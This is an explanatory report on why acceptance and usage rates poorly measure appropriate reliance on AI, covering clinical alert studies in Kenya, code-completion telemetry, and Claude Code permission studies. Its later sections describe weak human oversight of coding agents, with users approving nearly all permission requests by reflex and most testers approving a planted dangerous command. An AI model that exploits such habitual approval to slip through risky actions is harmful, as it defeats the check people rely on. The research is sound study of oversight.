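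Despite high use and near-perfect ratings, clinicians often didn't act on the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The records included notes from before the advice, so the reviewers could also see what the clinician had planned to do unaided.

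The review's most worrying conclusion was that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared at least partly in the final notes for 67 of them (58%). The researchers calculated that clinicians followed only 22% of beneficial advice.

A general reluctance to change plans could explain at least part of this gap, even if clinicians had no preference for bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the 37 visits with major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement calls. Most involved an omission by the model, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow good advice. The endorsements could still do harm by making a clinician more confident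 in a mistake.

### How Penda measured responses to red alerts

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of AI Consult that ran automatically. Whenever a clinician finished an important part of the notes, the model reviewed them and returned a colour. Green meant no concerns. Yellow meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could choose to read. Red meant a safety-critical problem. The clinician then had to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but could leave the decision unchanged.

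*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the alerts. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without showing them.

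Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response was red for at least one part of the notes. If a clinician fixed the problem, the model would review the new notes and probably return yellow or green. The rate therefore measures the clinician's final response to an alert instead of the first click.

At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing hardly any better than those who couldn't. If Penda had only had the log from the clinicians who could see the alerts, it might have thought that they were resolving a good share of them.

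The hidden alerts also showed that a red could disappear without anyone responding to it. In the comparison group, 45% to 50% of visits had a red on the model's first review of some part of the notes, but only about 40% ended in red. Clinicians presumably fixed some of the problems on their own as they added to their notes. An ordinary log would have counted those fixes as accepted alerts.

Penda then worked to lower the rate. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate among clinicians with alerts fell to 20%, while the comparison group's rate stayed at 40%.

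Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed technical problems before the main study period. During the first month, the system was often too slow to give useful feedback, and red alerts didn't always appear. An infant died that month after the model had raised several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

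The average also obscured the clinicians of most concern. By the end, the best-performing tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. Those with the highest rates of visits left in red got worse again towards the end, which Korom and colleagues suggest may mean they had disengaged generally.

### Whether red alerts marked real errors

A lower left-in-red rate is good only if the model's red alerts were justified. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error for each final colour the model assigned. The last column shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with alerts during the main study period.

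| | Errors when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green | Relative fall in errors with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% | 12.7% |

The colours indicated something about whether there was an error in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment, but not in tests. Physicians found no error in about a third of the treatment plans left in red, and found one in about a third of those left in green. A clinician who made every alert turn green would still have made many mistakes.

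The improvement was useful in absolute terms. For every 100 visits, about seven fewer had a treatment error and between five and six fewer had a diagnostic error when clinicians saw the alerts.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the figures in the older override studies. Reviewers in those studies answered narrow questions about one drug at a time, while Penda's reviewers judged entire visits. Because Penda's reviewers didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

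The notes are a bigger problem. The reviewers saw only what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with alerts wrote more, about 600 characters per visit by the end, compared with 490 for those without. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had alerts reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

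### What the rate shows after clinicians are rewarded for lowering it

Before the coaching, a visit left in red could mean that the clinician hadn't seen the alert, hadn't read it, or had read it and disagreed. Once managers were ranking clinicians by this rate, clinicians had another reason to clear the red. They could do that by correcting a mistake, but also by adding a sentence that cleared the alert or by going along with a bad alert.

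Some alerts were wrong. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections in red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. A clinician who rightly went ahead with the injection would rank lower than one who switched to tablets. The left-in-red rate is calculated as if every red alert were correct, so it can't measure appropriate reliance by itself.

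Some evidence suggests that clinicians were fixing real problems and not just clearing alerts. The physicians who rated the notes found a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors in the main period, compared with 4.3% in the first month. The reduction was also larger, at 18.0%, in visits where the model had raised a red alert about treatment. However, the estimates for the two periods overlap, and the software had also improved.

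When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks learning what one language model rated well in their notes, and another model from the same company may have used similar criteria.

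The same doubt applies to what clinicians learned. Among clinicians who had alerts, the share of visits in which the model's first review rated some part of the notes red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That is plausible, but clinicians may also have been learning which details the tool checked for.

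### The follow-up trial without rewards

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, which began four days after that study ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time nobody offered extra incentives to use the tool.

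The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

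Reviewers did rate the notes, including the diagnosis and treatment plan, more highly when clinicians had the tool. But the contrast between the groups may have been weaker than it looks. The trial took place in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably been using AI Consult the week before and may have kept what they had learned.

The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts comes closest to testing whether clinicians relied on the tool appropriately. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged 91.8% of the alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore 20% or 77%, depending on whether partly following the advice counts as acceptance.

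The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed some of it. A log that counted any change as acceptance would have recorded all of those as successes. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, most alerts were irrelevant and doctors were usually right to override them.

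## Coding assistants: when developers accept suggestions and approve actions

In early 2022, GitHub Copilot users saw about 22 suggestions per hour of programming and accepted about six. The software can also record what users do with the code afterwards, such as deleting a line ten seconds after accepting it, but it seldom records whether the code was right. Newer assistants, called coding agents, carry out whole tasks and may ask permission before they act, so people now approve or refuse actions as well as lines of code.

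### What can happen to a suggestion

Inline completion is the older kind of help. When a programmer pauses, a guess at what comes next appears in grey text after the cursor. Pressing Tab inserts the text, and typing something else makes it disappear.

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, kept tracking suggestions after users accepted them. The researchers worked at GitHub and had four weeks of records from 2,047 Copilot users. Users accepted 27 of every 100 suggestions shown. The table shows how many of those 100 suggestions were still in the file later. "Mostly unchanged" means the user had altered less than about a third of the text.

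| Out of 100 suggestions shown | After 30 seconds | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 13 |
| Unchanged or mostly unchanged | 23 | 20 |

Within ten minutes, users had deleted or heavily rewritten about a quarter of what they accepted and left about half of it unchanged.

These retention figures are more informative than an acceptance rate, but they don't measure whether the code is correct. A programmer may edit a suggestion because it was wrong, or because she had always planned to use it as a template. Code that stays in the file may contain a bug that nobody has noticed yet.

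Retention is better at exposing failure. Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, recalls an AI feature at Microsoft that people used repeatedly from its first days. More detailed logs showed that they were accepting its suggestions and immediately undoing them, then trying again because the first attempt hadn't been good enough. He recommends recording what happens to accepted text and what people write in place of rejected suggestions. The replacement text is a rough substitute for the unaided answer that most logs lack, although the programmer has already seen the AI's suggestion.

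Products also differ in what they count as a rejection. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JetBrains, which makes programming software, separates explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key, from cases in which the programmer keeps typing. Acceptance is no simpler to classify. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool, Clover, that distinguishes five responses, and gave it to 55 students for a programming exercise.

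| Response to a suggested line | Average per student |
|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and left the line alone | 17.1 |
| Typed the suggestion out by hand | 1.3 |
| Pressed Tab, then edited the line at once | 17.7 |
| Pressed Tab, then deleted the line at once | 0.6 |
| Ignored it | 36.3 |

Clover treats only the first two as acceptance, which gives a rate of about 25%. A product that counted every press of the Tab key would report about 50% for the same students.

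### Acceptance and feeling productive

Ziegler's team wanted to know which of Copilot's usage measures best matched users' own sense of being productive. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot for free, and about 12% sent back answers that could be matched to usage records. The survey had 12 statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot."

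Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with people's combined answers about how productive they felt, at 0.24. That is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation between people. Measures of retention correlated even less, and the share of accepted suggestions that were unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation.

This result made acceptance rate respectable, and De Moor's team still cited it in 2026 as a reason for tracking the measure. The result doesn't show that the accepted code was correct, because nobody tested or read the code. A programmer who accepts a subtle bug may feel just as productive as one who accepts a correct line, at least until the bug turns up. Ziegler and colleagues interpret their result similarly, saying that a flawed suggestion that is useful to tinker with may be more valuable than a correct but obvious one.

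People can also be wrong about their own productivity. de Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and others in which experienced developers thought the AI tools of the time made them about 20% faster, when the tools made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but this difference between perceived and actual speed is the reason not to treat a survey as a check on the code.

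### The developer's own history predicts acceptance

If programmers judged each suggestion on its merits, one might expect its features to predict whether they accept it. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in about 66,000 logged suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. They counted a feature as important only if the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions was both statistically significant and more than trivial in size.

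Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous week, and to projects where acceptance had been high. They also tended to come after longer gaps between suggestions. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not clearly differ in length, similarity to the preceding code, how long they took to appear, or the time of day.

The researchers then trained a small model to predict each decision before the developer saw the suggestion. It was right 92% of the time on a test set balanced between acceptances and rejections. Its 12 inputs covered the developer's and the project's recent records and the version of the programming software, but not the suggestion itself.

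Developers may accept suggestions out of habit, but past acceptance would also predict future acceptance if everyone judged perfectly. Suppose one developer builds routine web forms, for which the assistant is right 60% of the time, and another writes code for unusual hardware, for which it is right 10% of the time. If both accept exactly the right suggestions, past acceptance will still predict future acceptance very well. The study didn't measure correctness, so its results fit both explanations. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the log doesn't include the factor most likely to matter, which is whether the suggestion matches what the developer was trying to write.

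One of their results may be evidence that developers did respond to quality. Acceptance was lower in newer versions of the programming software. The company guesses that the AI model, trained on older code, had become less suited to current work. If so, developers were right to accept less, but nobody checked whether the suggestions had got worse.

The Copilot data also suggest that acceptance depends on the person. Among American users, the acceptance rate was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% in weekday working hours. Closer analysis found that the time itself had very little effect, so a relaxed weekend mood probably doesn't explain the difference. People who mostly programmed at weekends accepted more whenever they worked, and everyone accepted slightly less at times that were unusual for them.

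### Raising the rate by showing fewer suggestions

An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, and the company that makes the tool controls how many are shown. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, added a filter to a coding assistant at their research centre. Before the assistant generated a suggestion, the filter used the developer's recent behaviour, such as typing speed and past acceptances, to estimate how likely they were to accept it. If the estimate was too low, the assistant made no suggestion.

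| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions for a suggestion | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Suggestions shown | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Suggestions accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted, as a share of those shown | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted, as a share of occasions | 18.4% | 22.2% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but measured against the same base as before, it rose by less than four points.

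The filter's test results give a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from removing suggestions that developers would have rejected anyway. On past data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. At those rates, it would have left 412 acceptances among 1,517 suggestions in the first period, an acceptance rate of 27%. More than half of the rise would therefore have happened even if developers had made the same decisions. The rest could have come from fewer interruptions or from anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the work people were doing. Only nine developers used the tool regularly, and the researchers didn't assign the filter at random.

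The filter also selected moments when developers tended to accept suggestions, and it did so before the AI had written anything, so it couldn't have been selecting for correct code. Developers presumably welcome help at some of those moments, but at others they may not be reading closely. Showing suggestions at either kind of moment raises the acceptance rate.

In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025), the same team changed only the timing of suggestions. Developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay, and 18.6% when the delay adapted to their recent responses. "Blind" rejections, in which the researchers judged that the developer had dismissed the suggestion without reading it, fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. A developer who had already resumed typing when a suggestion appeared would have rejected it however good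 it was.

JetBrains tested a filter more rigorously, by comparing users who had it with users who didn't. Acceptance rates were 33% to 48% higher with the filter, depending on the programming language. (These are relative increases, so a rate of 30% would become 40% to 44%.) The share of all code that came from the assistant was 10% to 14% lower, though those differences were small enough to be chance. A manager watching only the acceptance rate would have seen a large improvement, even though the assistant's share of the code did not rise and may have fallen.

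A company could raise the acceptance rate even more easily by a method Ziegler's team describe: cutting each suggestion in half and offering the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users who accepted the whole suggestion accept both halves, 27 acceptances out of 100 suggestions become 54 out of 127, and the rate rises from 27% to 43% with the same code in the file.

### Planted mistakes in a programming class

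The researchers in these studies didn't know which suggestions were wrong. Hutchison's team solved that problem by planting errors. They gave 55 students in a second-semester programming course at Temple University an hour to solve a standard exercise with Clover, which occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that decreased a counter that should have increased. The students didn't know about the planted errors. They passed the check if they ignored, deleted or corrected the line, and failed if they accepted it and left it unchanged.

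Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key failed a larger share of the checks. The correlation was 0.73, which is very strong for this kind of research.

Some of the correlation's strength is built in, because failing a check means accepting a planted line, which also counts towards the acceptance rate. A student who accepted every suggestion would have an acceptance rate of 100% and fail every check. The correlation would be high even if all the students were equally bad at telling good lines from bad ones and differed only in how often they accepted suggestions.

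The correlation still rules out the explanation that heavy users of Tab accepted so much because they were good at recognising correct suggestions. If they had been, they would have passed the checks and the correlation would have been near zero. A better measure of judgement would compare how often each student accepted planted lines with how often the same student accepted ordinary ones. A student who accepted 60% of the ordinary lines and 10% of the planted ones would be relying on the tool quite well.

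Failed checks correlated only weakly with the number of automated tests that a student's program passed (−0.17), as did the Tab acceptance rate (−0.10). With 55 students, correlations this small could easily be chance. The exercise also didn't separate students finely, since many either passed every test (22 did) or had a program that wouldn't run.

Another reason may be that some students tested their code instead of reading each suggestion closely. Students who ran their code more often did slightly better on the exercise, with a correlation of 0.26, but they also tended to spend less time looking at each suggestion and to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and then ran the program to see if it worked. A programmer who does this will look careless in a log of acceptances, but may be fine as long as the tests would reveal the error.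 Running a program will usually reveal a counter that runs backwards, but usually not a security hole.

The time a student spent before responding was also a poor guide. Longer times were associated with fewer failed checks (−0.26) but also with slightly worse results on the exercise (−0.17). A long pause may come from a beginner struggling to understand a bad line that an expert would dismiss at a glance.

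### Agents that ask permission

A coding agent takes an instruction, such as "fix the login page", and then reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked the user to approve each action. Users could instead let it approve every action automatically, and they could stop it partway through.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

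Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, the rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users are still supervising.

The news site The Decoder was more critical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. That alone doesn't show that they rely on the agent too much, because half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little to interrupt, and users can read the result when the agent has finished.

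There are better reasons to doubt that the figures show good supervision. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the original settings pushed everyone towards step-by-step approval at first. The users with 750 sessions were also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users had averaged about five sessions a day. They may have supervised the assistant this way from the beginning.

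Whether experienced users interrupt more often also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, one message from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert set off about 12. Novices and experts aren't the same groups as new and long-standing users. But if new users' turns were about as long as novices' and experienced users' about as long as experts', new users would interrupt about once in every 100 actions and experienced users about once in every 130, even though experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often per turn.

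An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. As with the takeovers in the MIT Autopilot recordings, most of these interruptions can't be read as evidence that the user caught a mistake.

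Two other results in the February study give conflicting evidence about whether users rely on AI appropriately. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users who rely on a tool appropriately should intervene less as it improves, but Claude assessed its own success, and the two trends may be unrelated. Among outside customers who build agents on Anthropic's models, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks go wrong more often, one would want people to be more involved in them. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

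### Do the people who delegate more do better?

Unlike the February study, the later one measured whether the work succeeded. A session counted as a verified success if Claude, reading the transcript, judged that the user had achieved their goal and found solid evidence such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. So the users who handed over more work per message also got better results, even when Anthropic compared similar tasks of similar value.

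That fits the idea that experts know what they can safely delegate. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts and partly reflect the same behavior. Claude rated users as more expert partly based on how precisely they gave directions and what they asked it to verify. Asking for tests makes a user look more expert, and it also produces the evidence needed to count a success as verified. Users may also look more skilled when a session goes smoothly.

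The study does show that novices gave up early more often. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, they abandoned 19% without a line of code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. In a usage log, those sessions would look like people turning away from a tool that was failing them. But more knowledgeable users often got a similar tool to recover, so at least some of the novices probably gave up too early.

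### Habitual approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. When Claude presents a plan for the whole task and asks whether to go ahead, users reject 39% of the plans.

Anthropic concludes that many users approve permission requests by reflex. The 97% approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, and Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, rejecting all 10 instead of one would lower a user's approval rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

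The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users don't approve everything Claude proposes. But it doesn't prove that they read plans carefully and permission requests carelessly. Reasonable people can disagree about the choices in a plan, and a user who rejects one may only want the steps done in a different order. A request to list the files in a folder rarely gives users much to dispute.

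Approving such requests without much thought can also be sensible if mistakes are easy to reverse. In the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of about a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible.

The approval rate also excludes users who are no longer asked for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without permission, and Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether. The 97% figure therefore includes few requests from the people most inclined to approve everything, and it omits the routine commands that users have exempted. The remaining requests should come from more cautious users and involve less routine commands, yet users still approve nearly all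 of them.

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the answer was recorded. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

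Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests.

The decline looks like the alert fatigue well known in hospitals, and it is the strongest evidence here that approval becomes a habit. But part of the decline could arise because testers who click through requests quickly see more of them in a session. Unless the software chose the moment at random, the group with 50 earlier requests would contain more of these hasty testers.

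Interpreting the catch rate also requires a false override rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for the testers. If they refused ordinary requests about as often as real users do, 3% of the time, then early in a session they were five or six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one, though they still approved most of the dangerous ones. By the end, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, so under the same assumption the content of a request made almost no difference to their answer.

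Anthropic had a reason to want a low figure. It published the study to justify replacing most requests for permission with an automated check, and the worse people are at reviewing commands, the stronger the case for that change. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and no real project would suffer if a command deleted it. A developer might well be more careful with a command that would wipe her own company's database. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

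The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), writing about the announcement, doubted some of Anthropic's other security claims and wanted outside confirmation of them, but he did not doubt this one. He wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was clearly not going to make them behave safely. The testers' results support his point about repeated requests, but they don't give a catch rate for developers working on their own code.

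## Other causes of high and low usage rates

Anthropic's testers might have refused more dangerous commands if the code had been their own, even with the same AI and the same programming skill. Many other circumstances can similarly raise or lower a usage rate. Most only make the rate misleading. A few, such as how much harm a mistake would do, also change how often people should follow the AI, so an evaluator who corrects for them will remove part of what they are trying to measure.

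### Who uses the tool and who gives up on it

An acceptance rate covers only people who still use the tool. Suppose 100 people each see 100 recommendations a month. Half like the tool and accept 40%, and half dislike it and accept 10%, so the overall rate is 25%. If 40 of the dissatisfied people stop using it, the rate rises to 35%, although nobody responds to recommendations differently. The number of recommendations accepted each month falls from 2,500 to 2,100. An evaluator can detect this by following everyone who started and counting those who have stopped as accepting zero recommendations.

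Studies of reliance also leave out people who never start using the tool. Chen (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, notes that these studies presuppose adoption, but a doctor, for example, may refuse to use a model that colleagues haven't endorsed.

An average usage rate can also be typical of very few users. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined workers who could use an AI tool to write cover letters when bidding for jobs. About 47% of them used it for fewer than one bid in ten, and 26% used it for more than nine in ten. Overall, the tool helped write 19% of the bids for which it was available, a rate outside both groups' ranges.

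In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer service staff an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Of those with access, 17.9% never used a suggestion and 6.2% used one in every chat.

In a trial at Alibaba, staff who had lower customer ratings beforehand tended to use the AI assistant more, so comparing users with non-users would have made the assistant look worse than it was. Because Alibaba had assigned access at random, the researchers could compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. They found that access raised ratings slightly, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

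The best-rated fifth of staff were an exception. The assistant lowered their ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Highly rated staff used the assistant less, which may have been good judgement for this top fifth, though a manager might have put it down to stubbornness.

### Which tasks people bring to the AI

Total acceptance can fall even when people accept more recommendations of every kind. In this invented example, a team gives an AI 1,000 tasks a month:

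| | Accepted in month 1 | Accepted in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 450 of 500 (90%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Hard tasks | 250 of 500 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| **All tasks** | **700 of 1,000 (70%)** | **624 of 1,000 (62.4%)** |

The team accepted more of the output for both kinds of task in the second month, but its overall acceptance rate fell because it brought many more hard tasks, for which acceptance is lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The team may have been trying the AI on harder work because it was gaining confidence in it, though a manager who saw only the totals might think it was losing confidence.

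The usual check is to apply the second month's rates to the first month's mix of tasks. Half of 92% plus half of 55% is 73.5%. Higher acceptance within each kind of task therefore raised the overall rate by 3.5 points, and the shift toward harder tasks lowered it by 11.1. The check works only if the categories capture what makes a task difficult. If the tasks classed as hard were more difficult in the second month than in the first, the correction is too small.

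Usage logs also leave out the tasks that people had reasons not to bring to the AI. METR had the reverse problem in an experiment that began in August 2025. It asked software developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up work was probably too low, because the tasks and people that would gain most were missing.

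One way to study task choice is to fix the total amount of AI use. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants made ten decisions and, at each of the first nine, could say whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that decision or a later one. The researchers acted on one answer from each of a random 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. The answers show which tasks people want help with, regardless of whether they like using AI in general. Workplaces could rarely copy this design, but they could at least list all tasks, including those done without the AI.

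### Default settings and the effort of saying no

*Imposing AI* (2025) collects examples of software that makes AI features hard to avoid. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, introduced AI comments on people's activities with no way to turn them off. Notion, a note-taking and database program, added an AI summary field to each new database, and users couldn't remove it with the menu option that deletes other fields. A company could measure how much a default like this raises usage by switching the feature on for a random half of new users and off for the rest, then comparing how many in each half use it a few months later.

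Once the AI is running, accepting its suggestions may take less effort than rejecting them. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Think Before You Accept* that chatbots often list many edits to a piece of writing and then offer to apply them all. A user can accept everything with one click but has to judge each edit to choose among them.

One study tested what happens when accepting and rejecting AI suggestions both take more effort. Students in a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

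| | Accepted without giving reasons | Accepted with reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| All suggestions (calculated) | 73% | 64% |

The overall acceptance rate fell by about nine points, and the students' choices improved. The extra effort therefore did more than discourage acceptance indiscriminately, although many of the written reasons were superficial. A third group could accept all the suggestions at once, but a configuration error prevented students who wanted only some of them from selecting more than one, so the experiment can't show how much a one-click button raises acceptance.

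Extra effort doesn't always stop people from overriding bad advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes earlier research on staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

### Workload and repetition

Time pressure can raise or lower usage. The freelance developers in Padmakumar's experiment relied on AI more when they had one hour instead of four. At Alibaba, staff used the assistant less when handling more chats at once, perhaps because reading a suggestion was one more thing to do. An evaluator should therefore compare rates at different workloads instead of assuming that busy people accept more.

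People may also respond differently to the same advice after seeing a lot of it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the decisions went on. Nothing the AI did could have justified this decline, because its advice was always appropriate and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own opinion.

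For other participants, the AI withheld its advice on some randomly chosen decisions and told them that it advised selectively. Self-rated experts showed a smaller decline and accepted more of the advice they got, while people who rated their knowledge as low tended to accept less. If a company made its AI give advice less often, acceptance could therefore rise in one department and fall in another even though the quality of the advice stayed the same.

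*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a mathematical model in which a judge becomes less responsive to an algorithm as it flags a larger share of cases, whether or not the flags are correct. In another of its models, the judge can see the outcomes and becomes less responsive as the algorithm makes more mistakes. Both would look like alert fatigue in a log. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need periods in which the number of flags changed but the error rate didn't.

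### Usage targets and spending caps

The best field evidence on usage targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company. The company gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an AI assistant for finding internal information. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones.

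Usage rose sharply, but the pattern was suspicious. Among people who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month. The researchers classified the queries and found that 31% were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

Three months later, after complaints, headquarters halved the target. Some branches applied the change at once and others kept the old target for months, so the researchers could compare the two. The lower target reduced usage by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of that fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed. These figures include people who sent no queries in a given month, so unhappy users dropping out can't explain them.

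Sales also rose by 7% among the sales staff. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees had been wasting time on the quota. That may be part of the reason, but the change saved the average employee only 29 queries a month, which seems too few to explain the whole rise. Branches also weren't assigned their dates at random, though their earlier sales trends were similar.

Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Amazon had scrapped the leaderboard and that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use to control costs. These caps would lower usage regardless of how reliable the AI was.

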